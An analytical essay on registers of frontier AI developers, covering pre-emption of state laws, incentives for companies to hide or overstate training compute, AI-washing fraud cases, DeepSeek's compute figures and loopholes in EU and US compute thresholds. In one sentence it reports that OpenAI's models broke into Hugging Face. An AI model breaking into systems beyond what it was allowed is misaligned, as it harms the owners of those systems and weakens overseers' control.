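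The FTC took a different approach in July, when it proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to pre-empt state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC's director, Alan Butler, believes the president also lacks this power. EPIC's argument seems stronger, at least until Congress acts.

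Congress has moved away from the administration's position. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to override state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A list of names and owners does not fit naturally into any of these categories, though a developer's lawyer might argue that it falls under transparency. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

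On 19 November Trahan published a revised version, under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stand. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count two rival bills of similar weight by 4 December, and none of the three would override stronger state laws. Democrats take over the House in January. So New York's register looks safer than it did in the summer, although nobody has settled who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" than a federal one. A weaker bill could also return. In October *Politico* published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

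Pre-emption might even give the country a better register. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and to do that it would have to find out who makes them.

### What governments could do instead

Liability after harm requires the government to know the least in advance. It keeps no list, and victims sue whoever caused the damage. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three federal bills, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, though it combines this with a regulator. A victim still has to know whom to sue, which was easy when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI wrote about it. If a model ran on rented servers and nobody admitted responsibility, the victim would see only the server's address. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a shell company like Hao Global, which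 had almost no assets to lose. A register of beneficial owners would therefore make liability more effective.

Voluntary reporting raises fewer constitutional problems, and the judges in the climate case suggested it as a less burdensome option. They also suggested that the state make its own estimates. A government can invite developers to report without knowing who they are, but a company can ignore the invitation without breaking any rule. Officials can make estimates without a company's cooperation, but only if they know the company exists.

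Testing agreements between developers and government evaluators could replace much of the information a register would collect, because an evaluator inside a company learns far more than a form would show. If the agreements are voluntary, the list of signatories is in effect a register of willing companies. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies by law, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Both go well beyond registration, and enforcing them would depend on a nearly complete list of developers.

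Outside auditors would reduce the government's work, since each developer would choose and pay its own. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. To find out who has missed the deadline, officials will need a list of the developers it applies to.

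## Whether developers gain more by hiding or by exaggerating

Whether a developer hides from a register or exaggerates to get onto it depends largely on the burdens and benefits of being listed. The simplest reason to hide is to save work and money. A company that stays under the European threshold avoids the duties that the law firm Wilson Sonsini lists for providers above it, which include testing models, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models from attack. A large developer that stays off New York's register also avoids paying a share of the office's costs. Staying off an official list also spares a company the attention that listing brings from protesters, litigants and rivals' recruiters.

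A true compute figure would also help rivals work out how far behind they are, and in some cases it would incriminate the developer. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior American official alleged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips, and declined to explain how the government knew about them. If the allegation is true, DeepSeek could not name its chips on a register without incriminating itself, and a fine for leaving them out would be a minor concern by comparison.

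Developers overclaim mainly to attract investors, engineers and customers. HEC Paris' *Forty Percent of AI Startups in Europe Don't Actually Use AI* reports that companies with the AI label raise 15 to 50 per cent more money than other technology companies, though some of that difference may arise because AI companies are better investments. Engineers want to work with large clusters, and *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of chips with no limits on use. Customers prefer a supplier that looks likely to keep up with the field. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) attributes much of the exaggeration about AI to competitive pressure.

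Governments could give developers further reasons to exaggerate. If officials reserved subsidised computing time or chip licences for recognised frontier developers, a place on the register would be worth money. If they used the register to decide whom to invite to policy talks, registered developers would gain influence, including over where to set the next threshold.

Companies will tend to hide from a list that only imposes duties and exaggerate to get onto one that confers benefits. The American export lists follow this pattern. Nobody lies to get onto the Entity List, but the firm in the Super Micro case allegedly signed false papers to pass as a lawful buyer of the servers. Belfield's proposal to let only supervised companies gather large numbers of chips would draw some secretive laboratories onto a register, but it would also give an ambitious start-up with one modest model a reason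 to exaggerate its plans.

### When a false declaration pays

Economists have analysed this kind of choice in much the same way since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A false declaration pays when

G > p · F

A penalty F deters a developer from misreporting only if pF is greater than G, where G is what the developer gains from misreporting and p is the chance that the authority detects and punishes it. If a developer gains $1 million by staying silent and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $10 million.

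New York's daily penalties add up to $365,000 over a year, which is 0.073 per cent of the $500 million in revenue that brings a developer into scope. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the expected penalty for failing to declare for a year is $182,500.

The gain can easily be larger than that. Suppose, as before, that each developer's share of the office's costs is about $1.7 million a year, and one developer doesn't file. If the office finds out after a year, the developer has to pay its share plus $365,000 and perhaps the Attorney General's penalty of $1 million, for a total of about $3 million. The developer can therefore expect to save money by not filing if the chance of detection is below about 55 per cent, or below about 82 per cent without the Attorney General's penalty.

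OpenAI or Google could not expect to stay off the list unnoticed, so even a small penalty gives them a reason to file. A little-known laboratory is less likely to be noticed, so the same penalty gives it less reason to file. Few companies with more than $500 million in revenue are obscure, but New York counts the revenue of affiliates, so the law could cover a small laboratory owned by a bank or an investment fund. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer.

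Europe's maximum fine is €15 million for companies with worldwide turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 per cent of turnover for larger ones.

| Yearly revenue (dollars or euros) | New York's daily penalty over a year | EU maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | Not in scope | €15 million, or 30% of revenue |
| Just over 500 million | $365,000, or 0.073% | €15 million, or 3% |
| 50 billion | $365,000, or 0.0007% | €1.5 billion, or 3% |

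For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, a 10 per cent chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of €150 million, which is probably more than it would save by not notifying a model. For a company with a turnover of €500 million, the expected cost is €1.5 million, and testing and securing a frontier model for a year could well cost more than that.

Those are maximum fines, and the Commission may impose much less. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail. That is reasonable for a provider that miscounted, but one that hid on purpose may expect that it can file late, apologise and pay nothing, which lowers p even if detection is certain. It risks more once the Office sends a formal request, because an inaccurate answer can itself lead to a fine.

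### Costs outside the formula

In serious cases the AI Office can go beyond fines and request that a provider restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the market. If a model earns €100 million a month in Europe, a three-month withdrawal would cost €300 million in sales, 20 times the fixed €15 million. New York bans operating without a filing, but section 1428 enforces the ban only with financial penalties.

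The monetary value of a reputation is hard to estimate, but reputation matters a good deal to a company that sells to banks and hospitals, because they are themselves regulated and may drop a supplier that has deceived a regulator. It matters less to a laboratory with no customers.

Personal liability changes the decision because the executives who make it would be punished themselves, whereas a company's fine falls on its shareholders. Section 1428 doesn't provide for prison sentences, but knowingly filing a false document with a public office is a crime under New York's general criminal law. An executive might therefore feel safer filing nothing than filing a false figure.

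The formula also omits factors that make lying more attractive. An executive can collect a bonus this year for a deception that costs the shareholders money three years later. A start-up about to run out of cash has little to lose, because it couldn't pay a large fine anyway. Such a company is also the most likely to exaggerate to investors.

### Companies that sold AI they did not have

The best-known early evidence of overclaiming is *The State of AI 2019*, a report by the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures. The firm examined 2,830 European companies that were regarded as AI start-ups. HEC Paris reports that only 1,580 of them fitted the description, which means 44 per cent did not. The press reported this share as 40 per cent.

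Not all of these companies had lied. The Quint's *40 Percent European AI Startups Not Actually AI*, citing *Forbes*, reports that websites listing start-ups had often applied the AI label. MMC's head of research thought that most of the companies would still have known about it. A company can therefore benefit from someone else's exaggeration by not correcting it. The survey is seven years old and can't show how many companies exaggerate today, when far more of them actually use AI.

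American regulators have since started to punish such claims under ordinary securities law. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed for four years that its AI could predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big", but the SEC (2024) found that it did not have this technology. Delphia paid $225,000, the same as New York's penalty for 225 days without a filing. Global Predictions paid $175,000. It had exaggerated its official status as well as its technology, falsely claiming to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor". A published register would give companies another status to claim falsely, though customers could at least check whether a company was on it.

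Neither company admitted or denied the findings. The penalties look small beside what an AI label may bring in. If the label caused the difference that HEC Paris reports, a start-up that would otherwise have raised $10 million would raise an extra $1.5 million to $5 million. Even if detection were certain, a $225,000 penalty would not outweigh the lower sum.

Prosecutors have gone further and brought criminal charges against individuals. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* reviews several cases, including that of Kubient, an advertising technology company whose software supposedly used AI to spot fake views of advertisements. Its stock market listing documents stated that the software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300 per cent more fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, the company had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive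 pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

A larger case concerns Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million. Saniger told investors that the app could complete purchases on any retail website "without human intervention", except in a few difficult cases. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, puts the true automation rate at "effectively zero". Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines allegedly completed the orders by hand. Quinn Emanuel adds that Saniger allegedly gave investors' orders priority so the app would work smoothly when they tried it.

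Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and in mid-2026 the case was heading for trial. Prosecutors say he restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and justified this by calling the data a trade secret. A developer could give the same excuse to an official who asked for the records behind a compute figure, and it would sound more plausible because compute figures often are trade secrets.

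In April 2026 prosecutors in New York's Eastern District charged officers of a company with misleading people about its finances. The company claimed to sell AI-driven business automation. Quinn Emanuel also cites figures showing that shareholders filed seven class actions over AI claims in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. On 30 October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He promised that "enforcement will be present" where investors don't get accurate information.

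The chance of detection is harder to estimate. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, continuing a decline. The agency's leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases, and they want staff to do more. Personal liability is also uncertain. Trevor Milton, the founder of the lorry maker Nikola, faced criminal charges over claims that included a video of a prototype that appeared to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill. The president pardoned him in 2025.

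None of the cases in Quinn Emanuel's survey concerns training compute, and none involves a frontier developer. These cases are good evidence that people exaggerate about AI when money depends on it, but weak evidence about how a company like Anthropic would fill in a government form. A large developer with a well-known model has less need to exaggerate, since customers can try the model themselves. On a frontier register, exaggeration is more likely to come from a start-up that has raised money to build a large model and has not yet built it.

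### DeepSeek's low figure

Outsiders can't always tell whether a wrong figure is too high or too low. In December 2024 DeepSeek released its language model V3. The technical report, DeepSeek (2024), states that the full training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this came to $5.576 million. The following month DeepSeek released R1, which builds on V3, and investors around the world sold technology shares. Critics suspected that DeepSeek had understated its costs.

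Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* found that suspicion implausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the smaller number goes into the formula for training compute:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about a third of the European threshold. The reported chip time provides a second check. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main part of training, and Epoch AI put each chip's peak at 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second for the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek used. At full speed the chips would have performed about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, so DeepSeek would have achieved 23 per cent of the peak. Epoch AI thought this rather poor and judged the reported cost to be, if anything, high for such a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours,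 which is close to DeepSeek's figure.

These checks make the report credible, but they don't verify it. Anyone can count V3's parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but the number of training tokens is DeepSeek's own figure. If the company had trained on three times as many tokens as it reported, and understated the training hours to match, the true total would have been close to 10^25 FLOP and the published model would have had the same number of parameters. V3 also beat Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice the compute DeepSeek reported for V3. Epoch AI attributes this to better design, which seems the likelier explanation, but undeclared training could also explain it.

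Patel and colleagues challenged the figure on different grounds, arguing that treating the $6 million as V3's cost was like taking one item on a bill of materials for the price of the whole product. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, and estimated the cost of its servers at $1.6 billion. DeepSeek's report had said plainly that its figure left out earlier research and experiments. Both could therefore be right, since DeepSeek priced the final training and Patel and colleagues priced everything the company owned. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* found that outside estimates of V3's cost ranged from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

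R1 caused a similar argument. Its first paper gave no compute figure, and Patel and colleagues claimed that DeepSeek had left it out because it would have revealed more chips than the company wanted to admit. Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $1 million, and thought the true cost was as likely to be higher as lower. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000 in the journal *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this came on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times DeepSeek's figure for R1, and an official comparing the two could not have known whether Epoch AI had guessed too high or DeepSeek had reported too low.

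Even the official figure depends on which work is counted. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports DeepSeek's statement that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s. That is about 41,000 chip-hours, or $82,000 at $2 an hour, so most of the $294,000 must have been spent on other stages of the work.

In the same publication, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100 chips, which it had used for preparatory experiments. American officials had said in June 2025 that it also had large volumes of H100s, bought after the United States restricted them. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Each side had reasons to prefer its own answer, and nobody outside DeepSeek could inspect the cluster.

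A low compute figure could have helped DeepSeek by hiding any chips it should not have had and by making its engineers look exceptionally efficient. A company that wants to impress may therefore understate its compute, and an official who assumes that boastful companies always report high numbers would miss this.

### One figure for investors and another for officials

Companies have long reported one profit to shareholders and a different one to the tax authority. Much of the gap is lawful because accounting rules and tax law differ. Tax law may let a company deduct the cost of a machine sooner. But the incentives differ too, since a high profit pleases shareholders and a low one reduces the tax bill. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, reported profits of about $2.3 billion to shareholders for 1996 to 1999 and tax losses of about $3 billion for the same years.

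A company that exaggerates to investors may not exaggerate to everyone. Frank, Lynch and Rego (2009), in *Tax Reporting Aggressiveness and Its Relation to Aggressive Financial Reporting*, found that American companies that pushed their reported profits up tended to push their taxable profits down in the same period. Accounting and tax rules differed enough for managers to do both at little cost.

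An AI developer can likewise give different figures to different audiences. It tells investors about its chips and spending, while a regulator asks how many operations it used to train a particular model. A company with 10,000 H100s can truthfully tell investors that its cluster performs more than 10^26 operations a year and tell the European Commission that none of its models took more than 10^25 to train. A dishonest company could make the same two statements, so the gap between them is a good reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that anyone has lied.

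Some companies have paid tax on profits they invented. Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2004), in *How Much Will Firms Pay for Earnings That Do Not Exist?*, studied 27 companies that the SEC had accused of inflating their profits. Many had included the invented profits in their tax returns. Together they paid an estimated $320 million in tax on $3.36 billion that they had never earned, or nearly 10 cents per dollar. One plausible reason is that a large gap between the profits reported to investors and those reported to the tax authorities might have made either group suspicious.

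Even a register that imposes only burdens could attract false entries. A start-up that has told investors it is a frontier developer might be embarrassed if New York's published list omitted it. A fee of $1.7 million would be worth paying for an entry that helped it raise $1 billion.

Tax inspectors can compare a company's tax return with shareholder accounts that an outside auditor has signed, an advantage that an AI office lacks. *Book-Tax Differences and Internal Revenue Service Adjustments* (Mills, 1998) found that American inspectors proposed larger corrections for companies whose reported profits exceeded their taxable profits by more. Since 2004, larger American companies have also had to explain the difference between the two profits on a tax form. Investors usually hear about a developer's compute in presentations and interviews, which no auditor checks, and section 1428 does not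 require a developer to explain how those statements fit with its filing.

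## Whether the threshold can be measured and policed

An official can check a developer's compute figure only if the rules specify which operations count. Before a large model goes on sale, its developer may run hundreds of small experiments, generate artificial training text, train helper models and restart the main run after a crash. Two honest engineers could include different parts of this work and get different totals for the same model.

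The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on counting training compute that is far more detailed than the Californian or New York statutes. The guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### What counts in Europe

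The provider must generally count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes any computing that directly changes the model's parameters, from the start of pre-training to the end of fine-tuning. If the provider starts from an older model's weights or merges several models, the computing used to train those earlier models counts too.

Many developers now train partly on synthetic data, which is text that another model has generated. If outsiders can't get that text, the developer must count the operations used to generate it. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computing for all 100.

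The provider may leave out synthetic data that anyone can download, tests that don't improve the model, and experiments that fail or only teach the engineers something. It may also leave out the training of helper models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The largest exemption is for distillation. A developer that trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, parent model doesn't have to count the parent model's training.

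There are reasons for these exemptions. The Commission points out that public synthetic data may look the same as other public text, and a developer that had to count its safety tests might run fewer. But the exemptions make the total depend on facts that outsiders can't see, such as whether an experiment failed.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting nearly everything a project spends, including on parent models and abandoned versions. They argue that narrow rules encourage developers to move work into exempt categories. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the R1 model that helped train it. R1 was itself built on V3, so it is hard to say which was the parent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended leaving out abandoned versions and repeated calculations.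 The Commission's rules fall between the two positions.

Two of the Commission's counting rules also affect outside checks of a figure. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an outsider who doesn't know which precision the developer used could be wrong by a factor of two. The developer also needn't count calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. An estimate based on chip use will include these repeats unless the developer subtracts them, while one based on parameters and tokens won't.

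### The 30 per cent margin

Providers may use any method of estimation if, in their "best judgement", the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. If a provider estimates 0.95 × 10^25 operations for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 to train, the estimate is accurate enough, because the margin extends to 1.235 × 10^25. Yet the estimate is below the European threshold of 10^25 and the true figure is above it. An estimate of exactly 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold, could cover a model that took 1.3 × 10^25.

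The company in the earlier example reported 30 per cent utilisation when its chips achieved 40, which falls just outside the margin. A report of 31 per cent would have been within it. A company that wants to look bigger could also use the margin, by registering a model that took 0.8 × 10^25 operations at 1.1 × 10^25.

A provider that knows its true figure is 1.2 × 10^25 operations shouldn't use the margin of error to place itself below the threshold. The Commission allows the margin because precise estimates can be difficult, especially before training ends, and it expects a provider below the threshold to keep monitoring its compute. The Act's presumption of systemic risk also depends on the operations actually used. But to prove bad faith, officials would have to show that the provider didn't believe its own estimate, which is harder than showing that the estimate was too low. They may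 never see the estimate, because a provider that arrives at 0.95 × 10^25 has nothing to notify. The provider is supposed to document its assumptions, but the Commission would have to know to ask for the document.

The same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on whether its developer publishes the synthetic data used to train it. A developer might use 0.9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10^25 to generate data for it. If the developer keeps the data private, both amounts count, and it must notify the Commission because the total is 1.2 × 10^25. If it publishes the data, only the 0.9 × 10^25 counts, and it does not have to notify.

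Publishing the data gives it to competitors for free. At two operations per parameter for each token, 0.3 × 10^25 operations are enough for a model with 100 billion parameters to generate 15 trillion tokens. If the developer trained on the best tenth, it would have to publish 1.5 trillion tokens of carefully selected text. That will put off many companies, but not those that already give their models away. The annex doesn't specify when the data must become public or how long they must stay available.

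Casper and colleagues would also exempt free public resources, unless the same developer had released them shortly before starting on the model, for example within six months. This rule suits a register because publication dates are easy to check. They would require an itemised report that an auditor could follow, listing every estimate and exemption. From this, an official could at least see that the developer had left out 0.3 × 10^25 operations and ask why.

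### Gaps in the drafting

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four ways to make a model more capable without as much training compute. They wrote while President Biden's order was still in force, and lawmakers have since dealt with some of the gaps the paper describes.

The first gap was that Biden's order didn't specify whether fine-tuning after the main training run counted towards the 10^26 threshold, so a developer could have stopped below it, then continued training and called it fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They chose this figure because, in a well-known set of experiments on language models, 14.4 per cent more compute reduced prediction error by 2 per cent, about the smallest improvement that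 researchers could distinguish from chance.

The AI Act already counts fine-tuning towards its compute threshold, and so does California's SB 53 when the developer builds on an earlier model. Counting it is simpler than the 15 per cent rule, under which a developer could fine-tune a model trained with just under 10^26 operations until the total reached nearly 1.15 × 10^26 without crossing the threshold.

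Europe treats a company that modifies somebody else's model more leniently. In the European Commission's view, such a company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 operations and an independent one adds 0.25 × 10^25, the total is 1.15 × 10^25, but the second company has added only 28 per cent of the original compute and apparently has nothing to notify. Work done on the first provider's behalf counts towards the total. Casper and colleagues would also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer.

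The second gap is the reuse of models, mainly through distillation. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a model built this way may need only a tenth of the compute needed to reach the same ability from scratch. A developer could train a parent model above the threshold, never sell it, and distil it into a product below the threshold. They suggest that the law could either cover any model whose parent was above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^24 in Europe and 10^25 in the United States.

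The Commission has since done the opposite and exempted the parent's training. The first remedy would close the gap more precisely, but it requires officials to know about a parent model that the company may never have released. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* describes a version of New York's RAISE Act that covered models distilled from frontier models. California's law has no such clause, and New York later rewrote its act to match California's more closely, so the clause may have been dropped.

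The third gap is model expansion, in which a developer adds new, untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. This saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the thresholds for expanded models to half their usual level, or more cautiously to a fifth, which in Europe would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to train the original weights in the total, so a developer can't restart the count from zero, but they don't adjust for the compute saved.

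The last gap is run-time compute, the computing a model does to answer a question, which neither Biden's order nor the AI Act counted. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can save about 99 per cent of the training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer. They would convert the extra run-time compute into equivalent training compute and add it to the total. On their figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 to answer a request. If the developer raised that to 10^14, the model would count as if it had taken 10^26 operations to train.

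The computing power a model uses to answer questions would be hard to record on a register. The same model can run for a second on one question and an hour on another, and once a developer publishes the weights, users decide how long it runs. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the rate at which this computing power can substitute for training differs for mathematics and coding, and that officials would have to monitor hundreds of much smaller models. They also note that the substitution makes every answer more expensive, which limits its appeal as a way around the law.

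### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Run-time computing became more important when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. OpenAI had trained the model to reason through a problem before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, pre-training was thought to take about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported, industry observers estimated that later training took 10 to 20 per cent, and they expected that share to rise. Ordinary practice had thus reached the 15 per cent that Pistillo and Villalobos chose to mark unusually heavy fine-tuning.

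Reinforcement learning also makes the count harder. The model's attempts look like private synthetic data, so the Commission's rule would seem to cover all of them, including the failures. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from a tenth of them, the writing takes 2 × 10^24 operations and the learning takes 6 × 10^23. Applying the usual formula only to the text the model learned from would miss more than three quarters of the total. Estimating from chip use is also difficult, because chips usually reach a much lower share of their peak speed when generating text than when training on it.

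Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a compute threshold leaves open. If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the lost work count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training? They also ask about a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful model that falls below the threshold. They think these questions can be answered, but different states may answer them differently, so the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

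According to Caputo (2025), while developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, officials could track chips to see who was making the next advance and use compute to predict roughly how capable it would be. Caputo saw increasing evidence that this period was ending. Chips would still show which companies were large, but a model's training compute would be a poorer guide to what it could do.

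### Companies or models again

The revenue test in the American laws is easier to check than the compute test, since accountants measure revenue by established rules, but it misses companies funded by investors rather than sales. A laboratory could raise $3 billion, spend $1.2 billion a year on research and sell nothing. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so the laboratory could afford several a year without becoming a "large" frontier developer.

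Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold of $1 billion a year would cover that laboratory. Four imaginary companies show how the tests differ.

| Company | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | AI research above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up that spends $300 million a year and trains one very large model | Yes | No | No |
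| Bank that trains one very large model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technology company that makes only small but very capable models | No | Yes | Yes |

Of these four, only the bank meets both of New York's tests and would have to file there.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI bill, seems at first to reject Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. It calls generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". Small organisations can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, while such a threshold could cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. Cuéllar, one of the report's three leaders, had helped to propose a national registry of models in 2023.

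They also consider compute a poor measure on its own, because it ignores how people use the model, and they would use it at most as a first filter. They find two other measures more promising for safety policy: how a model performs in tests for dangerous abilities, and how much effect it has once people use it.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the California report warns against customary measures of a business, such as headcount, that take no account of AI. Spending on AI research also measures the company, but a bank's mortgage business would not push it over a threshold based on that spending. The criticism applies better to New York's revenue test.

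Ball and Ramakrishnan object strongly to using test results as the trigger, because if finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Outside testers could look instead, and Bommasani and colleagues see it as an advantage that other people can repeat such tests. But test results and evidence of a model's effects, like the European criteria for designation, only help officials judge models they already know about. The developer of a model that anyone can download may not know who uses it.

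Growth in reinforcement learning weakens a compute threshold but hardly affects a spending test, because money spent on any stage of training counts as research spending. Both could miss a small company that downloads a capable model and spends heavily on run-time computing to give it more thinking time, since the company would have neither a large training run nor a large research budget. A test of abilities could identify such a company if the testers allowed the model as much thinking time as the company does.

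A spending test is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers work meant to produce models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so a company could stay out by describing its aims modestly, as it could with the surveys of AGI projects. It could also record some research spending as customer support. Casper and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the rules applying to any model that crosses either one. A developer could pay people to write its training data, which would take a lot of money but little compute, or generate the data by machine, which would take a lot of compute but little money. To avoid the rules, it would have to keep both figures below the thresholds.

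### How many models will cross the line

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated this growth. They assumed that the computing used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models that developers release. They divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models covered at the end of each year, with the range they considered 90 per cent likely.

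| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The available counts are consistent with the early part of this forecast. Pistillo and Villalobos put the count at around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, with none known above 10^26. By April 2025, Kumar and Manning reported about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Epoch AI later identified 33 above 10^25, apparently around the middle of that year, which was already within the range forecast for December. That count is now too old to test the forecast for 2026. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023 and found every true count within their range, but this was an easy test because they had built the method using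 data from the same years.

The number of entries on a European register would likely differ from these totals. The totals include models sold only in China and image or video models that the Act may not cover, but they leave out models that a second company has modified substantially.

If all 165 models in the median forecast for 2028 were on the AI Office's list, each of its 40 or so safety staff would oversee about four. A list of companies would be much shorter, since Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024.

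Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to assess whether the state's definition of a frontier model is still accurate.

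The threshold could also move with the field, for example by being set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model to date. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 15 new models a year will meet that threshold and that this number will stay roughly constant until 2028, so the workload would be predictable. But a developer can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold unless it knows the compute of the largest model, which a rival may be keeping secret. The regulator would have to publish the threshold every few months, and anyone could multiply it by ten to learn the largest model's compute. Rounding the published number would partly hide that figure.

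### Stopping just short

A developer can also avoid the register without lying, by ending its training run early. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers will do this and release models that are more prone to error than necessary. The increase in error may be small. On the scaling figures that Pistillo and Villalobos used, stopping at 0.95 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^25 raises a model's prediction error by only about 2 per cent.

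Nobody has shown that AI developers limit their size to stay below a threshold, but companies in other fields do. French companies take on extra labour duties when they reach 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found unusually many companies just below that size and a sharp drop at 50.

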